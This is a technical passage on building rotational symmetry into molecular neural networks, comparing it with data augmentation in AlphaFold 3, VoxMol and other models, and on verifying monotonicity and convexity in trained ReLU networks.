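A network can avoid listing the angles if its hidden features include vectors. Each atom adds up the unit vectors that point to its neighbours. The sum has length 1 in the hexagon and √3 in the triangles. The squared length of the sum of n unit vectors is n plus twice the sum of the cosines of the angles between each pair. For an atom with 20 neighbours, 20 vector additions therefore give the sum of the cosines of all 190 angles.

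Vectors still need a non-linear step, and the usual one is a gate. An ordinary network computes a number s from invariant quantities, applies an activation σ, and multiplies the whole vector v by the result. Rotating the molecule doesn't change s, and

σ(s)·(Rv) = R(σ(s)·v),

so the gate commutes with every rotation R. The additional cost is small: three numbers per vector and one number for its gate.

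However, four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron, as in methane, have unit vectors that add up to zero, and so do four neighbours at the corners of a flat square. A single layer that only adds these vectors can't distinguish the two arrangements.

### Spherical harmonics and fixed products

Spherical harmonics describe a direction more finely, using 2l + 1 numbers at each degree l. Degree 0 is a single invariant number and degree 1 is a vector. For a direction (x, y, z), degree 2 consists of xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1, up to constant factors. Each of these five sums to zero over the four corners of the tetrahedron. The last one sums to −4 over the square in the xy-plane, so degree 2 distinguishes the two arrangements.

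A rotation mixes the numbers of one degree only with each other. A linear layer can therefore combine features of the same degree freely but can't mix degrees. To mix them, the network multiplies features. Two vectors v and w give nine products of coordinates, which fixed formulas sort into

- their dot product, which has degree 0
- their cross product, which turns like a vector
- five remaining combinations of degree 2.

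The constants in these formulas are the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which stay fixed during training. Combining features of degrees a and b produces features of every degree from |a − b| to a + b. A typical layer uses these formulas to combine the features of each atom's neighbours with the spherical harmonics of the neighbours' directions. Training adjusts a function of the distance between the atoms and the weights that mix features of equal degree.

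If a network keeps all degrees up to L, the computation needed to calculate these products directly grows roughly as L⁶, according to Lippmann and Hamprecht, so doubling L multiplies it by about 64. They credit Passaro and Zitnick with an equivalent calculation that grows roughly as L³, so doubling L multiplies the computation by about 8. The products are also poorly suited to graphics processors, which are fastest at large matrix multiplications.

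### Turning each atom's surroundings into a standard position

Canonicalisation avoids special layers. The method attaches three perpendicular unit vectors, called a frame, to each atom, and constructs them from the positions of the atoms nearby. If R is the matrix with these vectors as rows, then s = Rx lists the coordinates of a vector x within the frame. Rotating the molecule by Q changes x to Qx and R to RQᵀ, so the new coordinates are

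(RQᵀ)(Qx) = Rx = s.

Any network can now process s. To return a vector in the original space, the method multiplies the output by Rᵀ.

If messages between atoms contain directions, the network has to convert each message from the sender's frame to the receiver's, because the same direction has different coordinates in the two frames. The conversion takes some extra computing time, but the method avoids Clebsch–Gordan products, which are slow to compute.

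Frames can also make the output jump. Suppose an atom's first axis points to its nearest neighbour, and two neighbours 109 degrees apart are at distances 1.000 and 1.001. Moving the second inwards by 0.002 turns the axis by 109 degrees. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite proofs that no rule for choosing a frame can be continuous in every case. One remedy is to average over several frames, giving less weight to those that are close to jumping. A perfectly symmetric arrangement may not determine a frame at all, because the frame would have to share the arrangement's symmetry.

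### AlphaFold drops the built-in symmetry

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's series of models for predicting the structure of proteins. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the module that produces the structure in version 2 used a transformer that was equivariant to rotations and shifts. Each amino acid, the unit from which proteins are built, had its own coordinate frame.

AlphaFold 3 extends the predictions to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. It uses a diffusion network, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise over many steps. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, explain that this network works directly on raw coordinates, without frames or equivariant layers. Instead, it is trained on randomly rotated and shifted inputs.

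Abramson and colleagues had found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. Its frames, designed for amino acids, were also awkward for arbitrary molecules. They found that their new model didn't need equivariance and omitted it "to simplify the machine learning architecture".

AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes more accurately than the earlier AlphaFold-Multimer, but the training method, the data and most of the network also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry. AlphaFold 3 also returned molecules of the wrong handedness in 4.4% of cases on a benchmark of protein–ligand structures (a ligand is a small molecule that binds to a protein). Rotational symmetry doesn't rule out this error, because no rotation turns a left hand into a right hand, so a rotation-equivariant network can make it too.

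*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, which describes a similar model, identifies a weakness in the training procedure, which rotates the predicted and true structures into alignment before measuring the error. Suppose the true structure has two atoms at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the network returns these positions whatever the orientation of its input. Its training error is then zero. During generation, though, the noisy atoms might lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Moving them halfway towards the prediction puts them at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which shrinks the distance between them from 2 to 1.41. A low training error therefore doesn't ensure that the network handles orientation correctly.

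### Forces and the conservation of energy

An interatomic potential is a function that calculates the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Simulations of moving atoms use it to find the forces, which are minus the slopes of the energy. If a network with an invariant output E serves as the potential, the forces are equivariant automatically. Differentiating both sides of E(Rx) = E(x) gives

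Rᵀ∇E(Rx) = ∇E(x), so ∇E(Rx) = R∇E(x).

Forces derived from a smooth energy function E also conserve energy, whether or not E is invariant. When the atoms move from one arrangement to another, these forces do work equal to the drop in E, so the work is zero if the atoms return to where they started. A simulation still has small errors because it uses finite time steps.

A network can save computation by predicting forces directly instead of differentiating a predicted energy, but equivariance alone then doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved. In the plane, let the force on a particle at (x, y) be (−y, x). This rule is equivariant because the force always points anticlockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the force has size 1 and pushes the particle forwards all the way round, so the particle returns to its starting point with 2π (about 6.28) more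 units of energy after each lap.

A potential that is only approximately invariant under rotation produces forces that conserve energy but can twist an isolated molecule towards the orientation with the lowest predicted energy. If that energy falls by 0.01 units per radian as the molecule turns, the forces exert a torque of 0.01, and a molecule alone in empty space starts to spin. Frames that jump also cause problems, because the energy changes at a jump without any force doing work.

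Lippmann and Hamprecht consider built-in symmetry particularly important for the stability of long simulations, and note that higher-degree features help predict forces. They also report that relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry has become common again in molecular machine learning, partly because equivariant networks run slowly and need careful tuning. In their view, the evidence conflicts and does not justify a general rule for or against built-in symmetry.

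### Speed and accuracy on small molecules

Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, measured how much time local frames can save. Their network, LoCaFormer, follows the design of Equiformer, a widely used equivariant transformer, but replaces the Clebsch–Gordan products with local frames. They trained it on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules with calculated properties.

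The table gives average errors, where lower is better, and training steps per second on the same graphics processor. Gerhartz and colleagues took the errors for Equiformer and MACE, another network based on spherical harmonics, from earlier publications. The two energies are those of the highest occupied and lowest empty electron orbitals.

| Model | Polarisability (atomic units) | Highest occupied orbital (meV) | Lowest empty orbital (meV) | Dipole moment (debye) | Steps per second |
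|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiformer | 0.050 | 14 | 13 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| MACE | 0.038 | 22 | 19 | 0.015 | not given |
| LoCaFormer, messages without directions | 0.057 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 0.030 | 4.5 |
| LoCaFormer, messages with ordinary tensors | 0.052 | 20.6 | 17.7 | 0.018 | 3.8 |
| LoCaFormer, messages with spherical-harmonic features | 0.054 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 0.020 | 3.3 |

LoCaFormer trained four to nearly six times as fast as Equiformer. Gerhartz and colleagues call its accuracy competitive, which is fair for the polarisability (how easily an electric field shifts the electrons). But its errors were at least a third higher than Equiformer's for the orbital energies and about two to three times as high for the dipole moment. Converting directions between frames made training 16% to 27% slower than sending no directions, but clearly improved predictions of the dipole moment.

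They also tried letting a small network learn the conversion between frames instead of calculating it. The output is still invariant under rotating the whole molecule, because the relative rotation between two frames doesn't change. On predicting the full polarisability tensor for 10,000 arrangements of one molecule, the learned conversion gave an error of 0.158, compared with 0.036 and 0.042 for the exact conversions. So a network with this guarantee can still be inaccurate if its layers pass directions on poorly.

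The same software allowed an unusually direct test of augmentation. If every atom receives the same random frame, the method reduces to rotating the whole molecule at random, which is ordinary data augmentation. Gerhartz and colleagues compared equivariant and augmented versions of one architecture on different fractions of the training set. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the data grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate with little data.

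The usual argument for built-in symmetry predicts the opposite, and ConvNeXt-C4 showed the opposite, gaining most on small image datasets. Lippmann and Hamprecht point to similar results with a different architecture and dataset. The comparison covers only two properties, the dipole moment and the energy of the lowest empty orbital.

### A comparison at equal compute

Many people expect built-in symmetry to stop helping once data and computing power are plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* on simulated collisions between rigid objects. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects with surfaces made of triangles. The network predicts the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. The direction of gravity is also an input and rotates with the scene, because the symmetry would otherwise be wrong.

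The ordinary network was a transformer with one token per triangle. The equivariant network, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, had a similar structure but also used features of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and rotations. Neither network used position vectors, so both were equivariant under reordering. The comparison therefore concerns only rotations, reflections and shifts.

Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and tried several network sizes for each budget. Error fell as a power of the budget for both the equivariant network and the ordinary transformer. The equivariant network's error was lower by a similar factor at every budget. Because it reuses each weight more often, it performs about 61 operations per weight for each training token, compared with 6 in the ordinary transformer. At the same budget and length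 of training, it has about a tenth as many weights.

In a second experiment they fixed the budget and varied the number of different training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network needed less data than the ordinary one trained without augmentation. Randomly rotating the training scenes closed most of this gap if training repeated the data often enough.

The budgets count theoretical operations, not time. Brehmer and colleagues warn that two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and that their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Its advantage might therefore disappear if the networks were compared at equal training time instead. They defend the count as the best guide to what optimised software could achieve. The study also covers only one simulated task, in which the symmetry is exact.

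### Generating molecules

Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, compared the two approaches in networks that propose new molecules similar to a given seed molecule. Each network represents a molecule as a density on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid. VoxMol is an ordinary convolutional network trained on randomly rotated and shifted molecules. The equivariant version, E3NN, uses spherical-harmonic features.

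E3NN was so slow that Nowara and colleagues could train only a version with 0.5 million weights. One pass through the training data took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for VoxMol, which has 111 million weights. For each test, they generated 5,000 molecules from seeds that were either in their original orientation or rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The table shows how many of these molecules were chemically stable and how many were distinct.

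| Network | Weights | Stable: original / rotated seeds | Distinct: original / rotated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN | 0.5 million | 41% / 41% | 95% / 95% |
| VoxMol | 111 million | 72% / 71% | 57% / 57% |
| VoxMol, no augmentation | 111 million | 66% / 61% | 75% / 83% |
| VoxMol, half the data | 111 million | 75% / 70% | 46% / 53% |
| VoxMol, smaller | 28 million | 67% / 64% | 77% / 81% |
| VoxMol, smallest | 7 million | 53% / 49% | 90% / 92% |

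The full VoxMol was almost unaffected by rotation and produced far more stable molecules than E3NN, although less varied ones. Its smaller versions, and those trained with less data or without augmentation, gave different results when the seed was rotated, so learned symmetry depended on having enough weights and data. VoxMol and E3NN differ greatly in size, which may explain the difference in stability, so the comparison doesn't establish whether built-in symmetry helps or hurts. Rotations by 90 degrees are the easiest test for a cubic grid, because they move cells exactly onto cells.

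Removing noise from a molecule in a single step was much easier to learn. VoxMol's denoised output rotated with the input molecule to a good approximation, even after training on only 1% of the data. This one-step test poorly predicted the generator's behavior because generation repeats many noisy steps.

### Averaging over rotations at test time

Nowara and colleagues also split a network's error into two parts: the error of its average prediction over orientations, and the variance of its predictions around that average. Suppose the true energy of a molecule is 10 and a network predicts 9, 11, 12 and 12 in four orientations. The squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 4, which average 2.5. The average prediction is 11, whose squared error is 1, and the remaining 1.5 is the variance. This split is always exact for squared errors, so if the task really has the symmetry, replacing a single prediction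 with the average over all orientations removes the variance and can't increase the total error.

Averaging the network's predictions over a finite group of rotations also guarantees invariance to those rotations, whatever the weights are, because rotating the input by a member of the group only changes the order of the rotated copies. If the output is a force or another vector, each prediction has to be rotated back before averaging. The network has to run once per rotation.

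Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on points in the plane from two classes. The classes alternate around the centre in a pattern that stays the same when rotated by 1/n of a circle. All the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The built-in version averaged the network's output over the n rotated copies of each point, in both training and testing. The augmented version also trained on the average over all n copies, but predicted from a single copy in testing. The table shows how many training points each version needed for at least three of five runs to reach 80% accuracy.

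| Rotations in the symmetry | Built in | Augmented, one copy at test time | Augmented, averaged at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | not reached with 6,400 | 50 |
| 8 | 800 | not reached with 6,400 | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | not reached with 6,400 | 1,600 |

The columns match because, with averaging in both training and testing, the augmented network performs the same computation as the built-in one. Adly found that their accuracy curves agreed to the last bit. This equivalence doesn't hold for networks whose hidden layers are also equivariant.

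The failure of the single-copy version doesn't show that augmentation in general needs averaging at test time, because Adly's training objective corrects only the average over the copies. For example, if the right answer is yes and a positive output means yes, outputs of 5, −1, −1 and −1 have a correct average of 0.5, but three of the four single predictions are wrong. Ordinary augmentation penalises the error on each rotated copy separately, so it would push all four outputs towards the right answer. The full VoxMol kept its results nearly constant without averaging at test time.

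Adly also tried averaging over rotations by the wrong angles. This performed worse than averaging over the right angles and, on the point estimates, worse than no averaging. He describes the study as exploratory, and a repeat with a finer range of training sizes was inconclusive about how quickly the benefit grows with n.

The group of rotations in space is infinite, so no finite average guarantees invariance under all of them. Averaging over the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself makes the output exactly invariant under those 24 and no others. Averaging over m random rotations reduces the variance part of the error by a factor of m on average. In the example above, ten rotations would cut it from 1.5 to 0.15 but require ten times as much computation.

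### Learned symmetry on an unseen input

Augmentation constrains the network only through its training error. Suppose all the training points lie at distance 1 from the centre, in every direction, and all have the label 0. The network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1)

returns 0 at each of them, because x₁ never leaves the interval from −1 to 1. It fits perfectly and is perfectly invariant on the training data. At distance 2 it returns 1 at (2, 0) and 0 at (0, 2), although one point is a quarter turn of the other. A network that receives only the distance from the centre must return the same number at both points, though that number may be wrong.

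The learned symmetry is approximate even on molecules like those in the training data. Nowara and colleagues trained networks to predict how far a molecule's shape is from a sphere. With augmentation, the full VoxMol's predictions for the same molecule in different orientations differed by 0.021 on average, while its average error against the true values was 0.054. Without augmentation, the predictions differed by 0.150. These averages don't limit how much the predictions can differ for a particular new molecule.

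Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, cite proofs that the average output of an infinitely large collection of networks is exactly equivariant if the networks are trained on fully augmented data from different random starting weights. This holds because a suitable random start makes a network and its rotated counterpart equally likely, and training on augmented data affects both in the same way. The average over a finite collection is only approximately equivariant, and a single network from the collection has no such guarantee.

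Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues average the weights from different moments near the end of one training run. For very wide networks, they prove that this reduces the error from broken symmetry by more than the general improvement from averaging would explain. Their experiments on images and molecular graphs showed the same effect. The averaged network runs as fast as before and follows the symmetry more closely, but its weights still don't guarantee that the symmetry holds.

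## Ordinary networks checked after training

A network trained without constraints may still turn out to be monotone or convex. If all its weights are non-negative, checking each weight once is enough to prove monotonicity. If the signs are mixed, they don't show whether the network is monotone, and someone has to examine the function itself.

### Why monotonicity is hard to check

Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A method that checked every network quickly could therefore be used to quickly solve every other problem whose "no" answers have short proofs, and few researchers expect such a method to exist.

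Wurm translates logical formulas into networks. For example, he builds the network for "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true when exactly one of a and b is true, in four steps.

1. Each variable becomes an input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Two units compute 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), which is 1 at z = 1 and 0 for z up to ½. Two more units compute the value of "not a", which is 1 at z = 0 and 0 from ½ upwards.
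2. For each clause in brackets, two units add up the values of its parts and cap the sum at 1.
3. One unit adds up the clauses, subtracts one less than their number and applies the ReLU. Its output g is 1 if every clause holds and 0 if any clause fails.
4. A new input t runs from 0 to 1, and the network returns ReLU(g − t).

With a true and b false, g is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the output drops from 1 to 0 as t rises. With both true, g is 0 and the output stays at 0. Fractional inputs can't make the output drop if no true-or-false assignment does, because Wurm proves that g is never larger at a fractional input than at the nearest true-or-false assignment. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

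Wurm's formulas have three parts per clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of about 1,200 units, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to rule out. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Wurm points out that existing robustness solvers can also check monotonicity. The problem is probably harder for networks with sigmoids, and he gives this as the reason monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or leave some cases unsettled.

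### Shallow networks

Limiting the depth doesn't remove the difficulty. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study whether a network's output is ever positive. A single hidden layer of 100 ReLU units can divide the input space into 5,051 flat pieces with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. The obvious method examines the pieces one by one. Under a common assumption about how hard logical satisfiability is, Froese and colleagues prove that this method is essentially the best possible. The exponent in any method's running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer.

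Wurm's last step extends this to monotonicity. If f has one hidden layer, then ReLU(f(z) − t) has two. For t ≥ 0, this second network's output decreases somewhere as t increases exactly when f is positive somewhere.

Convexity is easy to decide with one hidden layer. Gagneux and colleagues showed that it is enough to merge the units that bend in the same place and then check the signs of the output weights. With three hidden layers the problem is co-NP-complete. The hardness follows from Wurm's function g, which has three hidden layers and values between 0 and 1. A convex function on the whole space that rises along a line keeps rising without limit, so a bounded one must be constant. If the formula can be satisfied, g takes both values 0 and 1 and isn't convex; otherwise g is 0 everywhere, which is convex. The problem is in co-NP because "no" answers again have short proofs: two inputs are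 enough if the value at their midpoint exceeds the average of their values.

### Penalties during training

A penalty computed at the data points can miss a fall between them. The earlier network that fits three rising data points exactly,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) + 8·ReLU(x − 1.5),

has a slope of −3 between 1 and 1.5. Its data points are 0, 1 and 2. If the software takes the ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, as is common, the slopes there are 0, 1 and 5, so a penalty on negative slopes is exactly zero.

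Also evaluating the penalty at random points would soon find this fault, since it covers a quarter of the range from 0 to 2. With many inputs, the faulty region can be a tiny share of the space. If it fills one millionth of it, a million random points will all miss the region with a probability of about 37%.

### Certification by integer programming

In 2020, Xingchao Liu and co-workers proposed using a solver to certify that a trained network is monotone. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in a chosen input is a sum over the units that are on. In the example it equals s₁ − 4s₂ + 8s₃, where each s is 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. The solver minimises this expression over x and the three s variables, with linear constraints that tie each s to the sign of its unit's sum. Here the minimum would be −3, with the second unit on and the third off, and the solver would return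 an x between 1 and 1.5 as a counterexample. If the minimum is zero or more, the network is monotone on the whole region searched.

The proof is as strong as the proof from weight signs, but it holds only within that region and for the weights that the solver checked, so the solver has to run again after any further training. If the check fails, the trainer can increase the penalty and retrain, but later attempts may also fail.

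As in the food aid problem, the yes-or-no variables limit the size of network that a solver can handle, although one did certify the ordinary network in the COMPAS comparison. Cutting a deep network into blocks of one hidden layer and certifying each block separately is quicker, but it rejects some monotone networks. For example, it rejects ReLU(6 − ReLU(5 − x)), which never falls as x rises, because the first layer, ReLU(5 − x), does fall.

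### Counterexample search

Also in 2020, Aishwarya Sivaraman and co-workers used counterexamples to guide training. A solver looks for two inputs, one at least as large as the other, whose outputs are in the wrong order. Training then continues with such pairs added to the training data, and the search repeats. Each round repairs the violations the solver found but may create new ones. Only a search that ends without finding a pair proves monotonicity.

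One can also leave the network unchanged and correct its predictions. The corrected output at x is the highest value of f over all inputs no larger than x. Raising x only adds inputs to the search, so the corrected output can't fall. In the example it stays at 1 from x = 1 to x = 1.8, where f returns to 1. This guarantee holds for any weights, but every prediction requires an optimisation over the network's inputs.

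### An exact test for convexity

The test by Gagneux and colleagues examines each hidden unit at the inputs where that unit alone switches on or off. The function must bend upwards at each of these inputs. To check this, one keeps every other unit in its current state, sets the biases to zero, feeds 1 into the switching unit and reads the network's output, which must not be negative.

In their small network with a weight of −1 between the hidden layers, the unit u₁ switches where x₁ = 0. If x₂ is above 1, both units of the second layer are on and the result is −1 + 2 = 1. If x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, only q is on and the result is 2. If x₂ is below 0.5, neither is on and the result is 0. All three results pass.

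A single negative result proves that the network isn't convex. Having no negative results proves that it is convex only if every unit switches alone somewhere and only one unit switches at each bend. The function −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is −|x|, doesn't meet this requirement. Its two units switch together at 0, so there is nothing to test, and a program that ignores the requirement would pass the function even though it bends downwards. Gagneux and colleagues expect a slightly modified requirement to hold for almost every ReLU network, but they haven't proved it.

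The slow part is finding everywhere that units switch, because the number of flat pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Gagneux and colleagues build on an algorithm by Arturs Berzins that extracts the pieces' corners and edges in a few seconds for networks with up to ten layers of hundreds of units and millions of pieces. The algorithm covers only a bounded region, so the check can establish convexity only within that region.

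They used the test to count how often random weights give a convex function. For each of 36 designs with two inputs and two hidden layers of 2 to 7 units, they drew 10,000 sets of weights. With two units in each layer, about 1.6% of the draws had the sign pattern of an ICNN, and about four times as many were convex. With one more unit, the ratio of convex draws to draws with the ICNN pattern more than doubled. With seven units in each layer, the probability of drawing the ICNN pattern is 2⁻⁵⁶, so a network of useful size is very unlikely to have it by chance.

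### Two evaluations instead of a search

Many safety questions concern a network's range, the values it can return for inputs in a given box. A monotone network has its lowest value where every input is at its minimum and its highest where every input is at its maximum. With 20 inputs, the box has 1,048,576 corners, but evaluating the network at those two gives the exact range. If the output decreases as an input increases, that input's minimum and maximum are swapped.

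*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* extends this to functions that both rise and fall by building the network as the difference of two networks with non-negative weights, f = g − h. Over a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u, f lies between g(l) − h(u) and g(u) − h(l).

These bounds are always valid but may be loose. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| ranges from 0 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 2. Choosing g(x) = x and h(x) = 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. The same function can be written with g(x) = min(x, 1) and h(x) = max(x − 1, 0), which gives bounds of −1 and 1. No choice of g and h gives a narrower interval, because g must account for the function's rise of 1 and h for its fall of 1, and both add to the width.

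The width of the bounds is a simple formula in the weights, so training can include it as a penalty. Without the penalty, the bounds on a simple test function were 1.82 times as wide as the range found by sampling. With a moderate penalty, they were 1.004 times as wide, and accuracy didn't drop. A penalty 20 times as strong reduced the share of variance explained from 98.8% to 93.9%.

The table compares verification methods on the same kind of network, for the deeper of two designs.

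| Method | Width of the bounds relative to the sampled range | Time per box (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Two corner evaluations | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Interval propagation, layer by layer | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| CROWN, linear bounds on each layer | 1.26 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN, optimised linear bounds | 1.002 | 4,330 |

Interval propagation gives the same bounds because the two parts are monotone, so the method's only advantage over it is speed. The method also does badly on shallow networks. In a separate test on small boxes, its bounds for the shallowest design were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while those from a rival method that tracks more general shapes were 1.08 times as wide. With 100 inputs, the first method's bounds were 1.17 times as wide and the rival's were 360 times as wide. The experiments cover only regression on small test problems, and the bounds apply to the network, not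 to the physical system it models.

### Certifying systems with thousands of variables

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses corner evaluations to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof needs a function B, called a barrier certificate, that is low on all starting states and high on all unsafe ones. If B is at most some limit δ at one step, it must also be at most δ at the next.

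Suppose a tank's level x, between 0 and 20, becomes 0.5x + 2 in each step. It starts at 3 or below, and 10 or more is unsafe. Let B(x) = x and δ = 5, and divide the levels into cells from 0 to 6, 6 to 10 and 10 to 20. The highest level in the first cell, 6, becomes 5, so every level in that cell moves to 5 or below. The other two cells contain only levels above 5, so the condition doesn't apply to them. The starting levels are below 5 and the unsafe levels are above it, so the tank never reaches an unsafe level.

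The shortcut works because the step and B are both monotone, so their values at the corners of a cell bound their values everywhere inside it. In larger problems, B is a monotone network learned in training, and the step is a simulator that the method only queries. A freeway model with 1,000 variables took 151,001 queries and 542 seconds. A power-grid model with 13,659 variables took 13,666 queries and 787 seconds, but a biology model with 1,000 variables took almost four hours. On these models, the two earlier methods in the comparison ran out of memory or failed to finish within 12 hours.

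The proof assumes that the simulated system is monotone, which the method doesn't check. It also assumes that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Even when both assumptions hold, training may fail to find a certificate. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) relaxes the first assumption. It requires only the parts of the system to be monotone, and combines their certificates using a separate condition on how the parts are connected.

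### Slopes and faulty weights

Convexity makes some checks easier. Finding the smallest limit λ on how fast a network's output can change, in the 1-norm that LHCb uses, is NP-hard for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Froese and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for ICNNs. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so the steepest slopes lie far out, where the biases no longer affect them. λ is therefore the largest output the network gives with its biases set to zero, when one input is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. For the energy bill 2·ReLU(15 − t) + 3·ReLU(t − 20), the output without biases is 3 at t = 1 and 2 at t = −1, so λ is 3.

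Wurm also considers faults in the stored weights, such as those from radiation or imprecise hardware, and asks whether some weights within given ranges, together with some input, can produce an unsafe output. Answering this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if every unit just outputs its weighted sum. A network that is monotone because its weights are non-negative stays monotone under any fault that leaves them non-negative. If the network takes the absolute value of each stored number before using it, even a flipped sign has no effect.

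### Splitting a network that nobody constrained

The signs in an ordinary network do allow one general construction, which rewrites any ReLU network as the difference of two networks that are both monotone and convex. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, base it on the identity

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q.

Each value in the network becomes a pair (p, q), where p − q is the original value. In a weighted sum, a positive weight multiplies both p and q. A negative weight is replaced by its absolute value, and p and q are swapped. The ReLU then turns the pair into (max(p, q), q). Every step is a sum with non-negative weights or a maximum, and both preserve monotonicity and convexity.

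In the network ReLU(2 − 3·ReLU(x)), the inner unit becomes the pair (max(x, 0), 0). The outer sum becomes (2, 3·max(x, 0)). The outer ReLU then gives the two parts g(x) = max(2, 3·max(x, 0)) and h(x) = 3·max(x, 0).

| x | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Output, g − h | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both parts are increasing and convex, but the network's output, which is their difference, decreases. Every ReLU network can be split this way, including those whose output decreases everywhere, so the existence of a split proves nothing about the network's behaviour. Evaluating the parts at two corners of the input range does give valid bounds on the output, but nobody has trained the parts to make these bounds tight. For inputs between 0 and 2, the bounds are 2 − 6 = −4 and 6 − 0 = 6, while the output stays between 0 and 2.

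In deep networks the two parts become very large because nothing cancels inside them. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to 10, ten layers can produce parts of around 10¹⁰ whose difference is about 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, too few to recover that difference. Zimmermann and Loho shift both parts by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged, and correct them against the original network's values.

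They use the split to map which pixels led an image network to its answer. They scored these maps on the network VGG16 by six measures, and versions of their method did best on four. The best version placed the most important pixel on the object in 93.8% of pictures, compared with 88.7% for the best existing method and 45.8% for random maps. An existing method, LayerCAM, did better on the two measures based on how the network's answer changes when pixels are removed.

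The four wins came from four different settings of the method, so no single version leads throughout. The version that reached 93.8% also uses a shortcut in the pooling layers that gives up the monotonicity and convexity of the parts. The SplitCAM maps use a setting of 0.4, whereas 0 would use the pure slopes of the parts and 0.5 would return a multiple of the original network's slopes. The results suggest that the split can produce useful pictures, but they don't bound what the network does on any input.

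### Transformers

Reordering the inputs to attention reorders its outputs in the same way, whatever the weights are. But sign constraints alone don't guarantee monotonicity or convexity in a transformer, because the proofs for monotone and convex networks rely on every step preserving the property, and three standard transformer steps don't.

**Softmax.** Raising one softmax score lowers the other weights. For example, the scores (0, 0) give the weights (0.5, 0.5), while (0, 1) gives (0.27, 0.73). As a result, an attention output can fall when an input rises, even if every number in the attention layer is non-negative. Suppose two tokens have one feature each, the score between two tokens is the product of their features, and each output is the weighted average of the features. If the features are 2 and 0, the first token's output is 1.96. If the second feature rises from 0 to 1, the output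 drops to 1.88, because more of the weight goes to a value below the first token's own. Softmax isn't convex either. With one score fixed at 0, the weight on the other is 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98 at scores of 0, 2 and 4, and 0.88 is above the average of 0.5 and 0.98.

**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (1, 2, 3) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and (1, 2, 6) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so raising the third feature from 3 to 6 lowers the second output from 0 to −0.46. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, doesn't have this problem after training, because it then applies a fixed scale and shift.

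Many transformers multiply one set of features by another, and a product xy can decrease when one of its inputs increases. When x is −1, raising y from 1 to 2 lowers xy from −1 to −2. Non-negative features avoid this, but their product still isn't convex, because it is 0 at (0, 2) and (2, 0) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1).

The LHCb construction doesn't depend on signs, but it needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change. The simple attention layer above has no such limit. With three tokens whose features are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's output is 0. Raising its feature to 0.01 raises the output to about 0.67, and this increase grows with the square of the other two features. Normalising the features first would keep them bounded, but the normalisation changes abruptly when a token's features are almost equal.

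The methods for checking trained networks don't apply directly either. The integer program, the convexity test and the split only work on functions made of flat pieces, and softmax, layer normalisation and products are curved.

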